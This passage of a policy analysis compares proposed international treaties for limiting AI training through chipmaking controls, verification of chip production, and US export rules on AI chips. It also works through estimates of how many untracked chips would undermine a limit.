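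*If Anyone Builds It* gives the reason for treating chipmaking machines more strictly than chips in its notes to a related treaty draft. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a chip plant can keep producing for much longer, even after its government withdraws from the treaty.

The rule on machines also covers sales within a country. Taken literally, it would require TSMC to get China's consent to buy an American etching machine for its Arizona plants, and SMIC to get American consent to buy a lithography machine made in Shanghai. Either government could stop the other's chip industry from expanding. China would probably lose more from a freeze, because its chipmakers are further from meeting their customers' demand. MIRI's summary of Article VI omits the requirement for the council's unanimous consent, which makes the rule sound milder than it is.

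Much depends on which machines the agreement covers. Members could freely trade equipment for making non-AI chips, but the same equipment often makes both AI processors and phone processors. Scher and colleagues leave the full list to an annex that negotiators would have to write. A broad list would let the council decide the future of most advanced fabs, while a narrow one would let a government build an AI chip plant by describing it as a phone chip plant.

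Article VI would also allow the council to cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. The cap should let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, without letting anyone stockpile. This could mean a large cut for chipmakers. Suppose that output, measured in computing power, has doubled every year and data centres replace their chips after four years. The stock is then about 1.9 times the output of the last year before the cap, and replacing an average of a quarter of it each year would take only 47 percent of that output. The doubling is an assumption, but any industry that has grown quickly will have more capacity than it needs for replacements.

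### How the related treaty draft differs

Those notes accompany If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has much the same Article VI, including the rules on sales. But it has no paragraph on production caps and gives control to a different body.

The proposed International Superintelligence Agency would have a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. The agency would assess each sale of machines for the risk of diversion or withdrawal, and neither the United States nor China could block a sale alone. This would suit countries such as Japan, which is still building its Rapidus fab. The United States and China would be less likely to accept it, since other governments could outvote them on the future of their own chip industries.

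Both drafts would also restrict sales of chips unrelated to AI. Members would need authorisation to sell non-members any chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process, or the machines for making one. TSMC's fab in Dresden could therefore sell car chips freely to members but would need authorisation to sell them to anyone else.

Taiwan's disputed status is a particular problem because an agreement that treated Taiwan as a non-member would normally deny TSMC the machines and materials it needs. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear example. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. A similar arrangement for chips seems workable if Beijing agrees, but it would give Beijing a veto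 over TSMC's new machines, and so a new way to put pressure on Taiwan.

Neither text forbids governments from subsidising fabs. Scher and colleagues even propose some subsidies, suggesting that governments could buy chips from small owners or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to monitored facilities.

### Limits on chip research

Article VIII would conflict with industrial policy more directly than the rules on production would. It would restrict research into better ways of making AI-relevant chips or their components, and into faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and members could not fund, host, publish or teach prohibited research.

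The paper proposes restricting chip design because more efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. It also proposes restricting manufacturing research because inspectors rely on advanced chips being so hard to make that only a few plants can do it. A cheaper or simpler method could let someone make advanced chips elsewhere.

A ban on improving chip designs might be worse for Nvidia than a production cap, because the company regularly brings out more powerful chips and could only keep selling existing ones. The CHIPS Act's $11 billion for research and the work on high-bandwidth memory at the Chinese memory maker CXMT would also come under review. Older processes used to make chips for cars and household goods would be largely unaffected.

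The draft does not specify whether research that only catches up with existing technology counts as an advance. If such research doesn't count, China could keep trying to reproduce ASML's EUV machines, which would give it an independent supply of advanced chips. If it does count, SMIC would have to stay several years behind TSMC while the agreement lasted. The United States and China could each veto the official definition, so this would probably be one of the hardest points to negotiate.

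Checking compliance would also be a large task. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ around a million people, though only a few thousand may be crucial researchers. They suggest that governments monitor the companies instead of individuals, because a small group could hardly build a chip plant alone.

### Better algorithms would weaken the limits

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Scher and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen each year to a third of what it was the year before.

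If that continued, a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^24 FLOP today. Governments could lower the thresholds to compensate, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. The equivalent of today's 16 H100s would be about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would reach a single home computer in roughly three and a half to five years. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

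Someone with a small illegal project would even benefit from waiting for better algorithms. Sixteen H100s would need five years to train a 10^24 FLOP model with today's methods. If their owner waited a year and a half before starting, training an equally capable model would take about eleven months, and it would be ready two and a half years sooner.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A new approach to AI that needed little compute could make chip controls largely irrelevant, and governments might get no warning.

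Article VIII would restrict research into training methods that greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs, and into ways to spread training across scattered chips. Research for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a broader ban, which covers any improvement in the efficiency of AI development and any research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning.

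Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce such limits because few people do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical. Governments would interview researchers, track their employment, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working with ordinary computers would be harder to find.

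The research limits would be useful even if they worked imperfectly. If they reduced the yearly improvement in algorithms from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5, a hundredfold improvement would take more than eleven years instead of just over four. The ceiling on training might also slow progress, since researchers test many ideas in large experiments. But the thresholds would still need regular cuts, and without research limits a cap on compute could lose most of its value within five years. Governments that wanted a longer halt would have to restrict what scientists may publish and study, which the paper describes as normally a bad idea.

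### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a milder Secure Chips Agreement, which would put conditions on chip exports without limiting production. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met safety standards set by an International AI Agency. Belfield modelled it on the NPT, whose members may export nuclear material and equipment only under international safeguards.

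Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would introduce the agreement in stages. Each chip would first get a unique identification number, and companies would report every transfer to a registry. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The next stage would add a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip, so that governments could hold the last recorded owner liable if a chip disappeared. Auditors would check a random sample of records against what they found in fabs and data centres. Later stages would add security features to the chips themselves and cut off states that had not joined the agreement.

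The burden on the chip industry would be small. A member could build as many fabs as it liked. In another paper, Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of chips made on processes finer than seven nanometres, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield's agreement would also limit AI development much less than MIRI's. Developers could still carry out very large training runs if they met the safety rules. Belfield sets the threshold for closer government scrutiny at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together. His agreement would restrict who may develop AI and under what conditions, but it would set no fixed limit on AI's capabilities.

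Belfield expected that, at least at first, the agency would consist of American allies and exclude China. He acknowledged that this would encourage excluded countries to build their own chip supply chains, but argued that American export controls already did so and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. He was only partly right, because Huawei already makes AI chips in quantity, though it still needs foreign memory for many of them. If Huawei no longer needed foreign memory, a state that failed the agency's safety tests could buy its chips from Huawei.

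### The Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes much tighter control of production. Its "Compute Pause Button" is a set of rules and devices that together could stop training above a threshold. Most of the authors are independent researchers, and one works for the campaign group PauseAI. They took most of their mechanisms from earlier work by MIRI researchers, so the proposal is not independent support for MIRI's approach.

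Governments would keep a register of the equipment and materials needed to make advanced chips, including EUV machines, chip design software, special gases and the bonding machines used to stack HBM. Every company making high-performance AI chips would also register its plants and report how many chips it made and who bought them.

Governments would set national production quotas, and a chipmaker would need a licence to make AI chips above a set level of performance or quantity. It would have to record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof log that inspectors could compare with its shipments. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its licence or its supply of machines and design software. Export rules would limit how many chips each buyer could purchase.

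The paper compares these quotas to those of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and to the US government's yearly production limits on narcotic medicines. The narcotics limits are the more encouraging example, because one regulator controls companies in a single country, whereas OPEC's members have often pumped more oil than they agreed to. If negotiators based chip quotas on existing capacity, governments would have a reason to pay for more fabs before signing.

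Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite as a precedent the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the American government paid farmers to grow less. They suggest that a similar mix of payments and penalties could keep chipmakers within their limits. Chip subsidies, which now encourage production, would then limit it. A fab's largest cost is equipment its owner has already bought, so leaving the fab idle would lose the owner a lot of money. Compensation might therefore be the cheapest way to get the industry's consent.

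The proposal leaves the training threshold open, though it mentions 10^25 FLOP as a figure that other proposals have used. Experts would lower the threshold whenever tests showed that better algorithms had let a model reach a known level of performance with less compute. This would keep the rules up to date but would not slow the improvements in algorithms, so the quotas would have to keep shrinking for as long as research continued.

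### Banning new AI chips

MIRI's commentary also includes the fallback described earlier, a ban on making new AI chips. Under such a ban, inspectors would no longer have to trace millions of chips to their owners, but they would still need to visit fabs.

Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production to a ban because they value the services that AI chips provide and think tracking is feasible. A ban would cut off new chips for uses that the agreement permits, such as running existing models. Data centres could use their old chips for some years, but as those wore out without replacement, an agreement meant to limit training would gradually limit the use of AI as well.

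A production ban alone would also do little at first to lengthen breakout time. Chips already in data centres could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run within minutes or hours if their owners ignored the agreement. To prevent that, governments would have to destroy the existing chips or wait for them to fail. If they removed both the chips and the supply chain, by one estimate a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to develop superintelligence. This would give the strongest protection of any proposal here, but it would also cost the chip industry by far the most.

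### What each proposal leaves lawful

The table shows what a member state could do with a fab that makes AI chips.

| Proposal | Own the fab | Expand it | Subsidise it | Export AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, with monitoring | Only if the US and China both approve new machines; output may be capped | Yes, but not for prohibited research | To members, normally; to others, normally not |
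| Draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Yes, with monitoring | Only if the international agency approves new machines | Yes, but not for prohibited research | To members, normally; to others, normally not |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Yes, with chip registration and audits | Yes | Yes | In large quantities, only to states that meet the safety standards |
| Pause Button | Yes, with registration and a licence | Only within a production quota | Yes; payments could also reward lower output | With a licence and within the buyer's quota |
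| Ban on new AI chips | Only for making other chips | Only for other chips | Only for other chips | No newly made AI chips |

Subsidies are the least restricted activity in the table, but subsidising a fab achieves little if the fab cannot get machines or permission to produce. Under the MIRI agreement, a government could pay for a building in Arizona or Hokkaido and then find that China had blocked the equipment. A cautious finance ministry would therefore ask for the council's consent before paying for the building.

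## Does building chip plants in more countries make a limit harder to verify?

Spreading chip production to more countries makes a limit harder to verify, because each new country adds a site to watch and often a government to persuade. How much harder depends mostly on which country has the plant and where its chipmaking machines come from. A council with a veto over new machines would in effect decide how many countries could make AI chips, and its inspectors would want that number to be low.

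Governments that subsidise fabs want chip production to be less concentrated. They see reliance on a few Taiwanese plants as a weakness, because one blockade could stop factories around the world. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the same concentration "a governance asset that should be actively preserved".

### Barnett's argument

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide whether to use it. He assumes restraint would work much as in MIRI's draft agreement, with a ban on large training runs, monitored data centres and tracked chips. He lists fifteen developments that could make such restraint impossible or very costly, including losing track of new chip production.

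The chip supply chain is so concentrated that inspectors could follow new production by watching a small number of sites. If many more plants could make AI chips, some of the chips might end up outside monitored data centres, and someone could use them to train a dangerous model. Untracked chips would also make other problems worse. For example, a more efficient training method is more dangerous when there are more unmonitored chips to use it on.

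Barnett rates each development by how easily governments could undo it. He considers losing track of new production "difficult" to reverse and releasing a dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. That seems right for chip plants, because a government can admit inspectors years after a plant opens, whereas nobody can recall software that thousands of people have copied. But the inspectors would arrive too late to record the chips the plant had already sold, and closing it would mean giving up an asset worth billions.

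Barnett advises, at minimum, letting chipmaking equipment go only to "jurisdictions likely to comply with some future verification regime". This would be hard to apply. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI, so the advice, read strictly, could rule out new fabs in Arizona. Barnett presumably means countries that would comply once their leaders took the danger seriously, but a fab can run for decades, and nobody knows which governments will take the danger seriously in 2040.

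He wants governments to act early because nobody can tell in advance how much proliferation would be too much. This is a good argument for cheap precautions, such as recording where machines go, but a weaker one for leaving most advanced production in Taiwan, since a long blockade could cost the world economy trillions of dollars whether or not governments agree to a limit.

### How inspectors would count chips

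*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the fab instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, and developers may learn to spread one training run across many smaller sites, so finding the largest buildings would not be enough.

Inspectors would count goods at several points and compare the totals. ASML could report every EUV machine it delivers, and the number of machines limits how many advanced wafers a fab can process. Inspectors would count wafers at the fab and memory stacks at the HBM plants. They would compare the parts arriving at the packaging plant with the processors leaving it. Each processor would carry a serial number through testing and server assembly to a declared data centre, where cameras or regular visits would confirm that it stayed. Scher and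 Thiergart also discuss chips with built-in location checks, but these probably need better protection against tampering, whereas physical inspections could start immediately.

The Blackwell fab in the earlier example should yield 210,000 processors a month. Each needs eight HBM stacks, so the packaging plant should receive 1.68 million. If it received that many but recorded only 200,000 finished processors, inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 80,000 stacks. The estimate of 210,000 assumes that 70 percent of pieces work, and that percentage is its least certain number. Each percentage point changes the estimate by 3,000 processors a month, which together have the computing power of nearly 7,000 H100s. Inspectors would therefore have to count rejected pieces as well as good ones.

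Inspectors would learn more about AI chip production from memory and packaging records than from wafer counts. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. Most advanced wafers become other products, such as phone processors, and inspectors would have to separate these from AI chips. But almost any large delivery of HBM is probably going into AI chips. AI's share of advanced wafers should rise as Nvidia's next chips move to the three-nanometre process, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

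A country's first high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or packaging plant may add more to inspectors' work than another processor fab would, because a fab in a country with neither still has to send its wafers abroad, where inspectors could count them again.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say chip tracking is technically sufficient for now. As a last resort, they would halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track. If governments lower the training threshold, they expect tracking to remain workable but controls on fabs to weaken, because a smaller and simpler plant could then make enough chips to matter. Both support international limits, and Koopmanschap co-wrote the Pause Button proposal. Their paper doesn't cover law, trade secrets or how rival governments would check each other's enforcement, and additional countries would probably cause the most trouble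 in those areas.

### How much is 1 percent?

Suppose the world makes 10 million H100-equivalents a year and inspectors lose track of 1 percent. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the missing 100,000 could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 25,000 seconds,

or about seven hours.

Production is now well above 10 million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips add up to 5.3 million in 2024 and 9.7 million in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts cumulative sales at about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly 4 million more than three months earlier, so the 2025 total is about 13.7 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that sales of computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026,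 this year's output would be about 34 million.

| Year | World output in H100-equivalents | 1% of output | Time for that 1% to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 53,000 | 13 hours |
| 2025 | 13.7 million | 137,000 | 5 hours |
| 2026, extrapolated | 34 million | 340,000 | 2 hours |

The 2026 figure fits what is known about the largest makers. Epoch AI expects 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Nvidia has supplied over 60 percent of the total, so if that share holds, world output should be below about 38 million. Google's chips added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. But Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, possibly because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

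The estimates for individual chips are also uncertain, typically by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* omits smaller chipmakers. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would halve the times in the table. None of this changes the result much, because even if output were half the estimate, the missing chips could finish the run in about four hours.

A fixed percentage is a poor standard for inspectors. If they track 99 percent of chips every year while production grows 2.5 times, the number they miss also grows 2.5 times. A better standard starts from the number of chips needed to complete a forbidden run, which depends on the threshold. The next table assumes the run takes a full year. Its highest threshold comes from *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, two proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

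| Ban on training runs above | H100-equivalents that could finish one in a year | Share of estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI ceiling | about 80 | 1 in 425,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP, mentioned in the Pause Button proposal | about 800 | 1 in 42,500 |
| 10^27 FLOP, in the two looser proposals | about 80,000 | 1 in 425 |

A count of 34 million is unlikely to be accurate to within 80. Under the MIRI ceiling, monitoring production could therefore rule out a large secret stock of chips but not a small one, so governments would also need whistleblowers, interviews and limits on research. With a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could miss tens of thousands of chips before those chips could reach it in a single year-long run, though better algorithms would eventually force governments to lower the threshold.

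The absolute number of chips outside the United States and China also matters. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If the same shares applied to 2026, the other 18 percent would be about 6 million H100-equivalents, spread over many countries. Someone would have to keep track of those chips, even though they are not missing.

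Finding chips already in use may be harder than tracking new ones. Barnett thinks so, and the available records support him. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these owners and leave around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, or about 3 percent of 2026 output.

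But new production will matter more each year. If the extrapolation is right, chipmakers will sell more computing power in 2026 than in all previous years combined, and the older chips will gradually wear out.

### What one more fab adds

Moving production to another country makes verification harder even if the world's total output stays the same. Imagine that every country with AI chip plants has a 2 percent chance each year of a serious gap in its monitoring, independent of the others. The chance of at least one gap among n countries is

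1 − 0.98^n,

or about 10 percent for five countries and 33 percent for twenty. The 2 percent is invented, and real risks would not be fully independent. But the example counts countries instead of plants for a reason, since a government that stopped cooperating could shut inspectors out of all its plants at once.

A new fab in a country that belongs to the agreement would need its own inspectors and records, but it might not add another government to the negotiations. Japan supplies machines and materials that other chipmakers need, so an agreement would require its cooperation even if its new chipmaker, Rapidus, never made an AI processor. An agreement would also require the cooperation of the United States, with or without the new fabs in Arizona and Texas. But a fab in a country with no other important role in the supply chain would add both a site to inspect and a government whose consent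 mattered. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that computing power in general is easier to verify when fewer governments have to take part.

Inspectors would lose track of the entire output of a fab in a country outside the agreement. Even a small plant processing 1,000 wafers a month, a tenth as many as the fab in the earlier example, would add 48,000 H100-equivalents a month if it had the same yields and enough memory. One month's chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in under 15 hours.

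As long as such a plant bought foreign machines, spare parts or HBM, other countries could still use suppliers' records to work out the most it could make, and their governments could stop the deliveries. Campaigners at If Anyone Builds It hope that the right to make and own chips would also give governments that build such plants a reason to join an agreement.

A country with its own equipment makers would be the hardest to verify, because inspectors would have no foreign delivery records to compare with its declarations. If it joined the agreement, inspectors would need access to its equipment makers as well as its fabs. The country could also sell equipment to third countries, so Barnett's minimum advice would work only if the country agreed to follow it.

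China is the most likely example. The lowest early estimate of Huawei's 2025 production differs from later counts by roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's figures for the mix of chip models. That is more than 1 percent of estimated world output in 2026. Because Huawei imported memory and processors, analysts had some foreign records to use. They would have fewer if the whole supply chain were Chinese.

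Chinese toolmakers would make verification depend more on what the Chinese government allowed inspectors to see. They would not add another government to the negotiations, because no serious limit could work without China.

### The case for building elsewhere

Much of the insurance governments want against supply disruptions, such as fabs for car chips, would not make inspectors' work harder. Supply security and verification conflict over advanced fabs, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, and even there the argument for keeping production in a few countries has a weakness.

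Having so much chip production in Taiwan makes verification vulnerable to war. Barnett lists a US-China military conflict among the events that could make restraint infeasible, and Taiwan is a likely place for one to start. A war could destroy the plants that inspectors had planned to watch. Governments would then hurry to build replacements at home, probably without waiting for inspectors. An agreement could more easily accommodate fabs in Arizona or Japan that had opened in peacetime and kept good records from the start.

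Inspections in Arizona would also avoid the problem of Taiwan's disputed status, since the American government could admit inspectors on its own authority. But a special arrangement for Taiwan would still be needed unless American fabs replaced the Taiwanese ones. As long as TSMC keeps its newest processes and most of its production in Taiwan, every plant abroad would be an additional site to inspect.

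Plants in rival countries could also make inspections easier to negotiate. If only one side had AI chip plants, it would have to open them to a competitor without getting similar access in return. The United States and China both have plants, so they could agree to inspect each other's. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

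Unlike nuclear sites, chip plants hold secrets of great commercial value. A Chinese inspector who learned how TSMC ran its machines in Arizona could help SMIC catch up, so TSMC would strongly object to such inspections. Inspectors could reduce this risk by counting wafers and parts as they entered and left, without observing the process. They would then depend more on records from HBM and packaging plants to confirm the totals.

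The exchange would also be uneven, because China would be opening a much smaller industry than the United States and its allies would. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, under 3 percent of the estimated world total. China might find that attractive, but the United States would have to decide whether reliable information about Chinese production was worth the access it gave up.

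This argument supports having some plants in both the United States and China, but it is much weaker for countries that neither power regards as a rival. A plant in one of those countries would give inspectors more work without giving either side much to trade.

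## Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

The United States could also use its export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods or services abroad, to bargain for access to Chinese plants. The same licence rule can protect American companies' lead and slow the spread of AI computing power to places that no inspector watches. A treaty would need only the second effect. American controls provide some of it, but they target China and a few other countries and do not restrict American developers. They would therefore help an agreement mainly if the United States were willing to lift them in return for one.

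### From the 2022 controls to the diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and it tightened both restrictions a year later. The bureau said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

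*Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the early rules relied too heavily on a chip's interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed could be changed after the sale. Officials also underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. A treaty that sets technical thresholds will face the same problems.

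Later updates to the export controls gave allies a reason to take part. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions for countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopted matching controls.

In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have covered chip sales to the whole world. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. Close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy nothing. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, each had a national cap on imported computing power, though companies that passed American security checks could import more. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial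 intelligence* (2025).

The diffusion rule was probably the closest any government has come to rationing AI chips worldwide, but it did not cap the United States itself. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which nobody had enforced, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### What the rules allow now

China can buy some AI chips under licence. US officials normally refused applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips until January 2026, when they began deciding case by case, as announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply, submit the chips to independent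 American testing and check who would use them, including remotely.

The supply condition puts American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, which is industrial policy. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Trump announced the 25 percent tariff on advanced AI chips at about the same time, so the government can now earn money from sales it used to forbid. It may not earn much, because Bessent says the Chinese have ordered few H200s.

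Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. Data centres in those four countries supplied computing power to Chinese customers over the internet, which American rules did not clearly forbid.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement also covers data centres that do so for companies from Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule took effect three days later, and data centres that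 already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

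VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates the threshold to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 38 days but would need more than six years for the example run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would therefore constrain a company that wants to train a leading model, but it is loose compared with MIRI's draft, which would monitor any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

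A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can. The exemption may reflect trust as well as favouritism, since Washington can punish American companies more easily, but it has the effect of an industrial subsidy.

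The restriction on renting has no such exemption. It also covers foreign data centres run by American companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It does not apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips there, though ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that officials will clarify this.

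China objected the next day. Its commerce ministry said the United States had "abused export controls" and broken an understanding between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

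### Practice for inspectors

An agreement would need records of who uses each large group of chips, and the November rule requires companies to collect some of these records. Exporters must find out whether a data centre's customers have owners in the listed countries. If the data centre's operator will not or cannot tell them, officials presume that the exporter knew of a violation.

The rule also contains definitions that treaty drafters could borrow. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that officials add up the chips in "linked data centers", separate sites that operate as one pool, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its capacity. An agreement would need a similar definition to catch a training run spread over several buildings. The rule also treats switching a data centre's chips from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer that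 needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, and WilmerHale notes that the exemption does not cover anything that generates new material. Inspectors under an agreement would have to draw similar lines between permitted and forbidden computing.

However, an inspector could learn from these records who a customer is, but little about what it trains. Under the rule, a company from an unlisted country can run a model of any size. When the United States rescinded the diffusion rule, it also removed its controls on exporting the weights, or learned parameters, of advanced AI models. The parties to an agreement might have wanted to keep those controls.

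Officials will get some practice from reviewing licence applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects about a hundred more a year, according to ChinaTalk, which is few enough for careful review. But enforcement may be weak. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although Commerce has to enforce it. A week later, ChinaTalk reports, Trump pressured Nvidia into reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned during an unresolved scandal over chip diversion and espionage. Huang had been the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls on China.

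The legal basis for the restriction on renting computing power is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale, the bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it has not become law. If a court struck down the restriction, Washington would find it harder to promise similar controls in a treaty.

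Other governments may start keeping records too. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia follows through, future inspectors would have a register to start from in one of the countries where they would most need it.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

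Export controls reduce the number of advanced chips that reach China, but they also make part of the trade covert. Unlike a licensed H200, a smuggled Blackwell processor has no recorded buyer. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes two early cases, in which the Chinese company iFlyTek rented Nvidia A100s through third parties and SenseTime was accused of buying banned parts through intermediaries.

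More recent evidence suggests that the practice has spread to China's best developers. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, according to ChinaTalk. Those laboratories could only have rented or smuggled the chips. DePue's analysis cannot show how many chips were involved, and it does not separate legal renting from smuggling, a difference that matters a great deal to an inspector.

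Renting is easier to estimate because data centres are large and have owners. ChinaTalk estimates that it supplies about a fifth of China's AI computing power. Among clusters good enough to train the most advanced models, the share is a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. These figures are very uncertain, since ChinaTalk estimated in April that renting supplied more than a third of the total. Even so, the rented chips probably have more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

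A limit on AI development would be easier to enforce on rented chips than on Chinese-made ones, because the operator knows its customers and can switch the chips off if a customer breaks the rules. Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia would be under Chinese control. For an inspector, well-supervised renting might therefore be better than a ban that moves Chinese developers to domestic chips.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues, by contrast, that H200 sales would increase the number of powerful chips in China and help it develop better models. Whether recorded sales are preferable depends on what Washington wants. To stay ahead of China, it would want fewer chips there, but to prepare for inspections it would also care about how many of them it could find.

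### How much time does a lead buy?

Some supporters of controls hope that a longer American lead would let developers slow down for safety without China overtaking them. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule on renting adds about six months to that lead if officials enforce it.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If China loses a share of its computing power and the rest keeps growing at a constant rate, the time it needs to recover is

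delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − share lost)) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

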